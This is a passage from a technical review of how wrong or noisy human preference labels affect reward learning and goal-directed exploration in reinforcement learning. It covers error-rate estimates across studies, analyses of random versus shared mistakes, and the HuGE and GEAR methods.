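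That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement it accounts for. Nobody tested whether the annotator would give the same answers twice. The program chose a third to a half of the pairs because the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed on them, and such pairs are likely to include many close calls. Near-tie errors may therefore account for part of the 39%. A habit of picking the first flight explains very little of it, since the annotator chose the first flight in 56% of the pairs without a tie and that flight had the higher reward in 53%.

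The highest error rates come from *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, in which Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human labels for two sets of recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, from the Adroit benchmark. The labels contradicted the programmed reward in 60% of cases in the pen-human set and 55% in the pen-cloned set. Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy and conclude that their quality limited what the agent could learn.

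Random mistakes alone can't explain an error rate reliably above 50%. If people try to pick the clip with the higher reward but judge it imperfectly, their error rate approaches 50% as their judgement gets worse, and random guessing gives 50% on average. To be wrong more often than that, people have to respond to something that tends to run against the reward. For example, they may prefer a hand that turns the pen calmly, while the reward is higher for the clip in which the pen is nearer its target position. If people really were trying to judge the reward, reversing every pen-human label would improve the labels, bringing the error rate down to 40%.

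Chance or the treatment of ties could also explain the result. With 100 labels, pure guessing would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18% of the time and at least 60 about 3% of the time, so the 55% figure means little unless the set is much larger. If 20% of the answers were "equally good" and the analysis counted them as contradictions, guessing on the rest would give 60% on average. Under any of the three explanations, the 60% is a poor estimate of how often people misperceived the states they were shown.

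The agent's performance does not establish how many labels were wrong. An agent trained on mostly wrong labels should do badly, and Yang and colleagues' agent scored reasonably well on both sets. But on the pen tasks it also learned partly by copying the recorded behaviour, so it could have done well with poor labels.

### Where the 25% comes from

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites two works for its 25% rate of disagreement. One is *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for testing ways to train chatbots on human preferences. The simulator uses language models in place of people and reverses their answers at random 25% of the time to imitate human inconsistency. The 25% is therefore a rate of random flips that the simulator's designers chose, not a rate of disagreement between people.

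The same paper reports measured disagreement among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who read an instruction and two replies and chose the better reply. A worker disagreed with the majority of three others 34% of the time.

To turn that into an error rate, one has to assume that every pair has a right answer and that each worker independently gets it wrong with probability e. The majority of three is then wrong with probability m, and one worker agrees with it as follows:

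m = 3e² − 2e³

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − m) + em

With e at 26%, m is 17% and the agreement is 66%. The 25% figure is, by coincidence, close to the error rate that the measured agreement implies for a single worker. It is too low as a rate of disagreement between two such workers, which would be 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38%. A researcher who reads 25% as disagreement will simulate annotators who are wrong about 15% of the time instead of 25%.

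It is doubtful that every pair of chatbot replies has a right answer. The workers couldn't call a tie, so they had to guess on any toss-up. If about two thirds of the pairs were toss-ups and everyone agreed on the rest, agreement would again be 66% without anyone having made a mistake. Both the workers and the language models also preferred longer replies, a shared bias that can't be detected by measuring agreement.

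*Similarity as Reward Alignment* also gives a wider range of 5% to 38% for realistic error rates, again from research on language models. A range that wide is sensible for testing whether a method tolerates errors, but it doesn't show how often someone comparing two pictures of a robot will pick the wrong one.

### Are experts more accurate?

The highest rates of contradiction come from people who probably knew the task well. The drone's annotator had written the reward, and the Adroit labels come from a collection that *Similarity as Reward Alignment* describes as labelled by human experts. The contractors with the 5% to 10% mistake rate had no relevant training. The tasks and standards differ too much to show whether experts are worse, but these results suggest that the choice of standard can matter more than the choice of annotator.

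A fair test would give experts and non-experts the same pairs and check both groups' answers against the correct ones. GEAR came close, with four groups labelling the same task, but Balsells and colleagues didn't compare the labels, only the agents that learned from them.

*AlpacaFarm* provides a partial comparison for texts. To recruit workers, the researchers gave 34 candidates a test of 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time. More than half of the candidates fell short. But with only 25 questions, a worker whose true rate of agreement is 70% will often score nine percentage points higher or lower by luck, so the test must have rejected some workers who were as good as those it accepted. It is also unclear how often the researchers would have agreed with one another. Without that figure, a worker's disagreement with an expert could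 reflect either a lack of skill or a hard question.

Pooling answers from many people raises a similar problem. None of the five methods tested in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) could predict the labels of a crowd of human annotators well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in the annotators' preferences. Their own method assumes a single annotator, and a program built on that assumption can't distinguish different preferences from mistakes. This should be less of a problem for state comparisons with a clearly stated goal, because "which is closer to the goal?" leaves less room for taste than "which is better?"

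### Language and vision-language models

Models that replace human annotators also make mistakes, and they are more likely than people to repeat them. In *AlpacaFarm*, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several language models and prompts, agreed with the human majority 65% of the time. The best single prompt for GPT-4 reached 68%, slightly above the 66% for a person. GPT-4's answers differed from the majority of its own repeated answers about 10% of the time; the corresponding figure for people was 35%. Asking GPT-4 again would therefore have changed few of its disagreements with people. These models date from 2023 and judged texts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

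Müller and Kudenko found that their small vision-language model had a position bias when it compared pictures of robots. Because of this bias, the model was right at most 70% of the time in four tasks, assuming it always made a choice. It would have reached 70% only if it was right on every pair where position didn't decide its answer. If it guessed on those pairs, it would have been right 50% of the time. This result is for one small model, and a larger one might do much better.

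The average accuracy also depends on how similar the images are, as Li and colleagues' pole-balancing test suggested. Under the Gaussian model of near-tie errors, the same annotator would be right 64% of the time on pairs with a true gap of half of s, the standard deviation of the annotator's distance estimates, and 98% of the time on pairs with a gap of three times s. A useful test of a model or a person would report accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps.

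### Which figures apply to single states

Some of the best evidence on still pictures comes from outside robotics, from web workers who compared circles and photographs for Shah and colleagues. The workers had no special training, and both questions had a correct answer.

| Study | What annotators compared | Annotators | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, 2014 | Circles; photographs of people | Web workers | True area or age | 6%; 13% wrong |
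| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018 | Clips of 1.7 seconds | Contractors without training in reinforcement learning | Not explained | 5% to 10% wrong |
| Balsells and colleagues, 2023 | Single states | Web workers with a good record | Control questions and completeness | 12 of 78 workers rejected; no error rate |
| *AlpacaFarm*, 2023 | Chatbot replies | Screened web workers | Majority of three other workers | 34% disagreed |
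| Merk and colleagues, 2025 | Clips of drone flight | The designer of the reward | Programmed reward | 39% disagreed |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Clips of a robot hand | Human experts | Programmed reward | 60% and 55% disagreed |
| Müller and Kudenko, 2026 | Pairs of images | A small vision-language model | Same answer in both orders | At least 30% wrong in four tasks |

The Atari range and the two figures from Shah and colleagues are the best guides to how often non-experts will misjudge single states. Neither is a perfect match, because Atari clips show movement, which a still picture doesn't, and comparing two circles requires no understanding of a task. Based on these figures, a reasonable guess is an error rate of about 5% to 15% when the picture shows everything that matters, the instructions are clear and people may answer "I don't know". The two scenarios for GEAR's workers give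 roughly similar rates, 4% and 18%, but they rest on made-up assumptions and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The disagreement rates for the drone and the robot hand don't show how often non-experts misjudge which of two states is closer to the goal, because they mostly reflect how well a particular formula matches what people value. The 34% figure for chatbot replies doesn't show this either, since many of those pairs may have no right answer. The figure for the small vision-language model does concern pairs of images, but it describes that model, not people.

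The 5% to 15% error rate is an average over many pairs. If a wall or the camera angle misleads people on one pair in twenty, the overall error rate could be as low as 5%, with all of the errors where the agent most needs help.

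## What wrong answers do when they define the reward

When the labels define the reward, a wrong label changes what the agent learns to do, not just where it explores. Enough correct labels can outweigh random errors, but if annotators share the same mistake, more labels only reinforce it.

### Random flips shrink the contrast

Suppose a share p of attentive annotators would call state 2 closer to the goal, and a random flip then reverses each answer with probability e. The program records "state 2" if the annotator chose it and no flip occurred, or if the annotator chose state 1 and a flip did occur:

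(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If 10% of answers are flipped at random, a state that 95% of people prefer gets 86% of the answers, and one that 60% prefer gets 58%. In general, flipping a fraction e of the answers multiplies each share's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. The state that most people prefer therefore stays ahead as long as e is below 50%. At 50% the labels are random, and above that the order reverses.

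A smaller contrast takes more labels to detect. The table shows roughly how many labels a pair needs for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right, if 60% of attentive annotators would pick the closer state.

| Flips | Share recorded for the closer state | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 65 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 103 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 268 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 1,690 |

For close pairs like this one, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 1.6 times as many labels at 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. So 1,000 labels with 10% flips are about as useful as 640 without flips, and 1,000 with 40% flips are about as useful as 40. Flips reduce the usefulness of labels proportionally more for obvious pairs, but those pairs need few labels anyway. If 95% of attentive annotators agree, the majority vote of three labels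 with 10% flips is about as reliable as a single label without flips.

Flips also distort the spacing between states. If 10% of labels are flipped, a share of 0.95 becomes 0.86, which reduces the fitted gap in the Bradley-Terry model from 2.9 to 1.8. The closer state can't receive more than 90% of the labels, so the fitted gap can't exceed log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, however far apart the states are. As a result, the fitted gaps no longer add up. Five steps with a true gap of 1 each shrink to 0.78 each, or 3.9 in total, but comparing the two ends directly gives 2.1. No single set of distances fits both, so training produces a compromise. Adding a constant chance of a random answer to the model, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this distortion if the assumed rate is right.

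### More labels don't correct a shared mistake

In the living room example, annotators who judge by straight-line distance wrongly pick the robot behind the couch 92% of the time. A single label is therefore right 8% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right about 0.5% of the time. With thousands of labels, the fitted distances converge to values that put the robot behind the couch 2.4 units closer to the goal than the other state.

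If only some annotators ignore the couch, the result depends on what share of the labels they provide. Annotators who account for the couch almost never get this pair wrong, because the driving distances are 4 metres and 2 metres. If 40% of the labels come from people who ignore the couch, about 37% of the labels are wrong and the order still comes out right. If 60% do, about 55% are wrong and the order is reversed. The order reverses at about 54%, so a modest change in who answers can make a pair that was slow to learn permanently wrong.

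Human labels have had this effect in practice. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports that the contractors' dislike of deaths in Montezuma's Revenge made the agent passive. In Pong and Breakout, they preferred clips in which the agent hit the ball, so it could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The researchers had expected such preferences to help exploration, but they created "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. None of these labels was accidental, and more labels from the same people would have made the problem worse.

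### Why networks memorise flips

The majority argument depends on having several answers to the same question. In most experiments each pair gets only one label, so only labels on similar pairs can outvote a flipped label. Whether they do depends on how the network generalises.

Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks first learn the patterns that many examples share and only later fit the exceptions. Their reward models had layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 weights connecting one such layer to the next. In one task, they trained these models on 500 to 1,000 labels. A network of that size can reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, if it is trained for long enough.

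The loss function makes the network likely to fit wrong answers, because unexpected answers change its reward estimates the most. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, a wrong answer changes the estimates 19 times as much as a right one. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* derives the general ratio, which grows exponentially with the difference in predicted reward and is 148 at a difference of 5. Wrong answers therefore have the largest effect on pairs that the network had judged correctly with the most confidence. Once the network has fitted a wrong answer, it also misjudges states that resemble those in the mislabelled pair.

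### Training leads the agent to overrated states

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead the agent, because training steers the agent towards whatever scores highest. Suppose 100 states are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model will overrate the highest-scoring state by 0.25 on average. If the agent can reach 10,000 such states, the average rises to 0.39, because a larger set of states is likely to include a larger error.

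A small overestimate can change the best policy. In the earlier robot arm and block example, when the reward continues after the arm finishes, finishing earns 20 and hovering beside the target earns 18. If a few flipped labels lead the model to score the hovering arm at 1.01 instead of 0.9, hovering earns 20.2, and the agent learns to hover.

Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward model is off by at most δ on average over the states and actions that a policy encounters, the estimated value of that policy's actions is off by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average. With γ = 0.95, that is 20 times the reward error, and 20 × 0.11 is the 2.2 that the hovering arm gained. With γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the factor is 100. The bound covers only the states that the current policy visits. Training changes the policy, and the new one may visit states where the reward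 model is much further off.

In the Atari experiments, the researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels. The predicted reward rose over time while the game score fell sharply. The labels in most of these experiments came from the game's own score, so an agent can exploit a reward model even without wrong labels, though wrong labels give it more to exploit.

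Fresh labels usually fixed the problem, because an annotator could mark down the exploit as soon as it appeared in the clips. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. But even with fresh labels, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy.

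### How bad are 10% errors?

Papers on this subject often cite B-Pref for the claim that even 10% wrong labels badly harm learning. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues ran two methods ten times each on four simulated robot tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button with an arm, and sweeping an object into a hole with an arm. The walking tasks used 500 to 2,000 clip comparisons and the arm tasks 10,000 or 20,000. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from error-free labels, but "often suffer from poor performance" when labels can be wrong. The quote refers to both Mistake, which flips 10% of the labels, and Stoc, which makes errors on near-ties.

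Later papers put this more strongly, dropping the word "often" and any mention of Stoc. According to Cheng and colleagues, the B-Pref results showed that "a mere 10% corruption rate" can dramatically degrade performance. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* says that 10% can degrade it significantly.

B-Pref presents its scores as graphs, but Cheng and colleagues ran one of its two methods, PEBBLE, on similar tasks and reported the numbers. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any labels, so that it has varied behaviour to show, and then trains it on a reward model learned from clip comparisons. With 10% of the labels flipped, the walker's average return fell from 877 to 749, a loss of 15%, and the four-legged robot's fell from 620 to 292, a loss of 53%. Success at pressing a button fell from 100% to 93%, and success at hammering stayed at about 37%. "Dramatically" fairly describes the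 four-legged robot's result but not the other three. The error-free scores come from a separate test, which seems to have used the same number of labels, and each figure is an average of only five runs.

The damage was much greater at higher error rates. The next table sorts the results by how much information the labels should carry if flips only remove information, using the factor (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. The base number of labels, N, was 500 for the walker, 2,000 for the four-legged robot and 10,000 for the button.

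| Labels | Flips | Worth in error-free labels | Walker, return | Four-legged robot, return | Button, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | None | 1.00 N | 877 | 620 | 100% |
| 2N | 20% | 0.72 N | 656 | 212 | 26% |
| N | 10% | 0.64 N | 749 | 292 | 93% |
| N | 20% | 0.36 N | 490 | 171 | 22% |
| 2N | 30% | 0.32 N | 431 | 165 | 22% |
| N | 30% | 0.16 N | 230 | 125 | 18% |

The walker's scores follow the arithmetic closely, with only the second and third rows out of order, so for that task flips mostly act like a cut in the number of labels. On the button task, 20,000 labels with 20% flips should have been worth slightly more than 10,000 labels with 10% flips, but they led to a success rate of 26%, compared with 93% for the smaller set. Runs varied a great deal, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be luck. The reward model had probably fitted many of the flips, or the agent had found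 states that the flips made look good, since the loss of information can't explain the difference. Doubling the number of labels barely helped on this task.

Methods designed to need fewer labels performed worse when some labels were wrong. Averaged over five error rates up to 30%, the walker's return was 692 with PEBBLE but 584, 537 and 211 with three such methods built on it. SURF, which scored 211, uses its reward model to label extra pairs, and Li and colleagues suggest that this multiplies the original mistakes.

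### When no answer beats a correct one

In B-Pref's tests with the four-legged robot, PEBBLE and the other method surprisingly learned better from an annotator who called near-ties equal, or who skipped pairs in which both clips scored badly, than from one who always picked the clip with the higher reward. Cheng and colleagues found the same with PEBBLE. The average return was 620 with forced choices, 743 with ties and 776 with skipped pairs. In the hammering task, success rates were 37%, 53% and 55%.

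One plausible reason is that a forced choice on a near-tie is correct but misleading. If one clip earns 10.0 and the other 9.9, the label "first" trains the model to treat the first as clearly better, whereas half a vote for each trains it to rate them as nearly equal. The effect isn't robust, however. With another method, MRN, forced choices did slightly better than ties or skips for the four-legged robot and clearly better in the hammering task. Declining to answer when people can't see a difference probably does little harm and may even help.

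### Atari: minor harm in most games

In the Atari experiments, a simulated annotator compared clips from nine games by game score, and the researchers reversed some of its answers. Each run used 6,800 labels and 50 million steps. Error rates of 5% to 10%, which the researchers had observed in their human annotators, had a minor effect in most games. The effect was serious in Montezuma's Revenge, where the researchers partly blame random mistakes for the poor results from human labels.

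The set-up helps to explain why this result is milder than the one for the four-legged robot. The agents first learned from an expert's demonstrations, so they didn't depend on labels alone. The reward model also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the influence of any single label. And by the arithmetic above, 6,800 labels with 10% flips are worth about 4,350 without flips, still more than the 3,400 in the paper's half-size runs. Some games, such as Pong, needed very few simulated labels in any set-up.

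Montezuma's Revenge rarely gives points, so most pairs of clips are ties in which nothing happens, and only a few labels contain information about what earns points. Flipping one of those labels can remove much of the evidence for a real reward or create evidence for one that doesn't exist. Sparse rewards can't be the whole reason, though, since Private Eye also has them and the paper doesn't single it out.

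### Learning from fixed recordings

An agent that learns only from recordings made in advance can't seek out overrated states in the same way, because the learning algorithm keeps its behaviour close to that in the recordings. Flips may therefore do less damage. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* tested this with 100 to 500 human-labelled clip pairs per task, reversing 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that weren't ties. Some of the human labels were presumably wrong already, so the first column below doesn't show results for error-free labels. The scores are for Preference Transformer, a standard method that learns a reward model. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to an expert.

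| Task and recordings | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, from an agent still learning | 74 | 86 | 50 | 59 |
| Hopper, half from an expert | 90 | 79 | 68 | 53 |
| Walker, from an agent still learning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 62 |
| Walker, half from an expert | 110 | 110 | 109 | 94 |
| Kitchen, partial | 59 | 59 | 59 | 51 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 53 | 53 | 45 | 50 |

The average score over the six tasks is 77 with no added flips, 77 with 10%, 67 with 20% and 61 with 40%. Scores on three of the tasks (both walker tasks and the partial kitchen task) hardly change up to 20%.

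The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 73% on some datasets, comes from a different method, DPPO, which trains the policy directly from predicted preferences without a reward model. DPPO's score on the second hopper task fell from 108 to 29 when 20% of labels were flipped, while Preference Transformer's fell by 24%. But DPPO scored 55 when 40% were flipped, so the flips alone probably didn't cause the drop. Results varied so much between runs that 73% is better read as a bad case than as the typical effect of 20% errors.

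The reward models got worse as more answers were flipped, even though the agent's scores stayed stable. In the walker recordings with expert behaviour, the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward fell from 0.50 to 0.33 with 10% flips, to 0.11 with 20% and to −0.14 with 40%. At 40%, the learned reward tended slightly in the wrong direction, yet the agent still scored 94. Half of the recorded behaviour was expert, which evidently taught the agent to walk regardless of what the reward model predicted. Yang and colleagues avoided this collection of recordings for most of their experiments because an agent that stays close to good recordings can do well even with a wrong reward, an effect researchers call the survival instinct. A benchmark like this makes wrong labels look less harmful than they would be for a robot exploring freely.

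In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published a noise test on recordings in which good behaviour was much rarer. A program compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of four tasks with the four-legged robot (walking, running, standing and jumping), and the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels. They reported "only a gradual performance decline". Their method averaged 847 over the four tasks without flips. With 20% of the labels flipped, it still beat every competing method, the best of which had averaged 631 without flips.

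Their method first learns from unlabelled recordings how actions lead to later states. It then uses the labels mainly to find a list of numbers that describes the task, instead of training a reward model. The labels still define what the agent pursues, but the method has far less to learn from them. In a related test on the same tasks, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. With 20% of them flipped, 2,000 labels should be worth about as much as 720 correct ones, which is still well above 200, so the score should decline only gradually as errors increase.

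### Errors that depend on the pair

All these tests used random flips, but people tend to make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In January 2026, Li and colleagues compared random flips with several kinds of feature-dependent noise. The table gives PEBBLE's average return over five runs when 20% of the clip comparisons were wrong. Scores aren't comparable between rows.

| Task | Random flips | Similar clips | Pairs the reward model is least sure of |
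|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 563 | 593 | 628 |
| Running robot | 584 | 539 | 488 |
| Four-legged robot | 175 | 160 | 206 |
| Sweeping | 217 | 516 | 187 |
| Hammering | 1,608 | 2,023 | 1,811 |
| Pressing a button | 1,103 | 1,741 | 1,151 |

Errors on similar clips did less harm than random flips in four of the six tasks, including all three with a robot arm. Errors on the pairs the model was least sure of also did less harm in four, though not the same four. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. One hybrid kind of noise targets pairs that differ in joint forces (or hand movement, in the arm tasks) and that the reward model is unsure about. It lowered PEBBLE's scores more consistently. Across the four error rates from 10% to 40%, PEBBLE scored lower with this noise than with random flips in 11 of 12 comparisons on the walking and running tasks, but in only 3 of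 12 on the arm tasks.

Li and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion, mainly because they concentrate on RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues built to filter out random flips. With RIME, errors on uncertain pairs were often much more harmful than random flips. At a 30% error rate, the running robot scored 182 with errors on uncertain pairs and 473 with random flips.

The test with uncertain pairs does not show that errors on close pairs are as harmful as other errors. In that test, the program reverses every label below a threshold, whereas a person's guesses on close pairs would roughly cancel out. Reversing them all teaches the model the wrong order, as a shared mistake would. The false labels also keep falling on pairs about which the model is still uncertain.

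### Wrong answers about single states

Li and colleagues also ran one of the few tests in which the labels compared single states. They gave vision-language models of three sizes pairs of images of a pole balanced on a cart, and the models chose the image in which the pole was closer to upright. The researchers then trained some agents on these labels and others on labels of which the same share was wrong because of random flips. A return closer to zero is better.

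| Wrong labels | Return with the vision-language model's errors | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, but an agent trained on its labels still learned to keep the pole up fairly well, whereas randomly flipping labels at the same rate ruined training. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's mistakes were on similar images, so the reward model could still learn to penalise a pole that was clearly falling. If all the mistakes were guesses on pairs too similar to judge, about 92% of the pairs must have been that similar, and the labels on the other 8% were all correct.

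At a 7% error rate, the result reversed, and the agent did better with random flips than with the model's own errors. The two larger models had only one run each, so this may be due to chance. The model's errors may also have been of a consistent kind, which would do more harm than the same number of scattered flips. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, the models were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs, and no agent solved the task with either kind of error. In one mislabelled pair, the model missed that the ball was already in the goal, and an agent trained on such labels learns to undervalue success.

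### Why 33.6% can do less harm than 10%

In a September 2026 study of how results scale with the amount of data, 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend held, but more data was needed. The four-legged robot, by contrast, lost half its score when only 10% of labels were wrong. Which pairs were mislabeled seems to explain the difference.

Suppose an annotator makes near-tie errors according to the Bradley-Terry model. Of 1,000 pairs, 668 are practically level and 332 have a gap of 5. The annotator guesses on the level pairs and gets 334 wrong, and gets about 2 of the clear pairs wrong, for an error rate of 33.6%. A second annotator labels the same pairs and makes only random flips, at a rate of 10%, which gives 100 wrong labels, about 33 of them on clear pairs. Mistakes on level pairs do almost no harm, because neither state is better. The second annotator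 has the lower error rate but makes about 15 times as many mistakes on the clear pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model also expects near-tie errors of this kind, so with enough labels it recovers the right spacing, which random flips would distort.

However, the same 33.6% error rate could come from a much worse case. If every pair had a gap of about 0.7, the annotator would be wrong on a third of them, with no clear pairs to make up for it. Settling the order of one such pair would take about 15 times as many labels as it would if the answers were perfect except for 10% random flips. Near-tie errors would still average out, but slowly. An error rate is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the size of the gaps is also known.

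People's answers seem to be closer to the harmless case. Cheng and colleagues asked five students from fields unrelated to robotics to compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot, telling them only that the robot should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. If these contradictions had been random errors, 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four correct ones. Yet 100 of the students' labels were enough for an agent trained with RIME to do several backflips in a row, and RIME's filtering alone could hardly have achieved that with so little information. Most of the contradictions were probably close calls, or cases in which the students' criteria differed from those in the reward function.

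## When answers only choose where to explore

A wrong answer does the most harm when it makes a bad state look rewarding, because the agent then learns to go there and stay. HuGE does not learn a reward from people's answers. It uses them only to train the goal selector, which chooses where to explore. In MIT's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, Torne says that an agent with a learned reward "would take the reward function too seriously".

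### One round of HuGE

Suppose the agent in the four rooms has explored most of its starting room and has once reached the doorway. In the method of Torne and colleagues, it then repeats these steps:

1. The program takes the final goal, a position in the top right room, and estimates how far each visited state is from it.
2. It draws one visited state at random, with better odds for states that seem closer to the goal. Suppose it draws the doorway.
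3. The agent begins an episode at its usual start and follows its policy with the doorway as its goal. It stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
4. The agent moves at random for a while, which may take it into the next room.
5. The program relabels the episode with the states the agent reached and trains the policy to imitate the relabelled examples.
6. Every so often, annotators compare pairs of visited states, and the program retrains the goal selector.

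In the experiments with people, the program asked for 20 labels after every 50 episodes. Tests with a simulated annotator in the four rooms suggest that fewer would be enough. Five labels at a time worked about as well as 20 or 100, but a single label was clearly worse.

The random moves in step 4 are essential. Torne and colleagues removed them in tests for Torne's master's thesis, an early account of the method, and the agent failed in the four rooms even when exact distances replaced the goal selector. A policy that imitates its own past behavior becomes more predictable over time, so it soon stops finding new states.

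The program also has to detect when the agent is stuck. Otherwise, an agent that pushes against a wall for thirty steps would record thirty examples of doing so, and its policy would learn to imitate them. Discarding these steps made learning much faster. If the agent's coordinates are available, the program can check whether they have stopped changing. For camera images, Torne and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether two pictures show states only a few steps apart.

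### How far to trust the estimates

The program picks a visited state s with probability

P(s) = exp(−α · d(s, g)) / Σ exp(−α · d(s′, g))

Here d(s, g) is the estimated distance from s to the goal g, and the sum runs over all visited states s′. α sets how strongly the estimates influence the choice. With α = 0, every visited state is equally likely to be picked, and with a very large α the program almost always picks the state that seems closest. Torne and colleagues call α a temperature, but it is the inverse of one, since a higher temperature normally means more randomness.

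Suppose the doorway has an estimated distance of 1, the middle of the starting room 2 and a far corner 4. With α = 1, the program picks the doorway 71% of the time, the middle 26% and the corner 4%. With α = 3, it picks the doorway 95% of the time and the corner about once in 8,500 picks.

The number of visited states also affects the picks. If the agent has visited one doorway state and 1,000 corner states, the doorway gets only 2% of the picks with α = 1, but 89% with α = 3. An agent that has spent a long time in a dead end therefore needs a larger α to get out. The lists of settings for HuGE give no value for α. GEAR's formula leaves it out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

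Random flips shrink the fitted gaps between states, which makes the choice more even without any change to α. With 10% flips, two states compared directly end up at most 2.2 units apart, so with α = 1 the farther one is at least a ninth as likely to be chosen as the closer one. With 40% flips, it is at least two thirds as likely. Noisier labels also made exploration less directed in tests by Torne and colleagues.

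A mistake that annotators share is more dangerous. In the living room example, annotators who ignore the couch make the state with the robot behind it seem 2.4 units closer to the goal than the state that is really closer. If the program had only these two states to choose from, it would pick the better one 8% of the time with α = 1, but only about once in 163,000 picks with α = 5. So a large α speeds up exploration when the labels are right, but can keep the agent in a dead end when they are wrong.

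### Robots that nobody resets

HuGE starts every episode from the same place, so somebody or something has to reset the robot and its surroundings each time. In the real-robot experiments, a mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners and a script wiped the drawing board. In GEAR, Balsells and colleagues avoid these resets by training one policy both to reach the goal and to return to the start.

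Without resets, the state with the best estimate may be out of reach. Suppose the robot has pushed a puck into a corner and hasn't learned to get it out. In the best-rated states, the puck is beside the goal, but sending the robot to one of them achieves nothing. In a simulated pushing task without resets, the robot reached far fewer of its chosen states with HuGE than with GEAR, even though HuGE gave it a whole episode to reach each one and GEAR picked a new one every five steps.

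GEAR adds a test before the choice. The program draws a batch of visited states and keeps a candidate g′ only if

p(s, g′) ≥ ε

where s is the robot's current state, p(s, g′) estimates how common it is in the robot's records for s to come first and g′ later, and ε is a threshold. The program then picks among the remaining candidates by estimated distance, as HuGE does. If none remain, the robot moves at random.

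The test works because, if the records often show the robot at s and later at g′, relabelling has given the policy many examples of that trip. If the threshold is too low, unreachable states get through, and if it is too high, the program rejects places the robot has only just discovered. Balsells and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as critical. They tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 in the four rooms, and 5 worked best.

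They also acknowledge that the test is valid only for a small set of systems, roughly those in which things stay put unless the robot moves them. Another weakness is that p measures how common the whole pair is, so in an unfamiliar position every candidate can fall below the threshold, even a spot one step back. The robot then moves at random, which is useful at the edge of known territory but may not free a robot that is stuck.

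### The case for robustness

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong answers can slow HuGE down but can't stop it from learning the best policy. Their argument depends on five premises:

- No label enters the policy's training.
- Imitating relabelled attempts leads to the best policy.
- Every visited state keeps some chance of selection.
- Random moves can take the agent from visited states to new ones, and eventually to the goal.
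- Somebody or something can recognise success.

The premise about labels is true of the training formula, which uses only the actions the agent took and the states it reached.

However, the labels influence which trips the agent makes, and therefore what the records contain. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed how this can affect the policy. Even with unlimited data, a policy that imitates relabelled attempts picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

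Q(s, a, g) × β(a | s)

Q measures how likely action a is to lead to goal g, with later arrivals counting for less. β is the share of past visits to s on which the agent took action a, whatever goal it was pursuing. In HuGE, the labels affect β by changing which goals the agent pursues.

Wrong labels can make the policy worse even when no label enters the training formula. Suppose that, from one spot, going left always leads to the goal and going right leads there half the time, so the best policy always goes left. If the agent has gone each way equally often, the new policy goes left two thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. If wrong labels have sent the agent to places on the right, so that it went right on 80% of its visits, the new policy goes left only a third of the time and succeeds 67% of the time.

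### Does imitation find the best policy?

HuGE trains its policy with the method from *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). They define the best policy as the one most likely to be at the goal when the episode ends, so an optimal policy need not take the shortest route. If the episode lasts 50 steps, a route of 10 steps is no better than a route of 40.

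Ghosh and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if every action has a predictable result and the data cover all the options. Their policy also receives h, the number of steps left. Suppose the records show that going left from state s led to the goal g in exactly h steps. If the agent copies that move, it arrives at a state from which g is h − 1 steps away, and the records contain a suitable next move from there. By repeating this, the agent reaches g in h steps. When results are partly random, a move that once led to g may lead elsewhere the next time.

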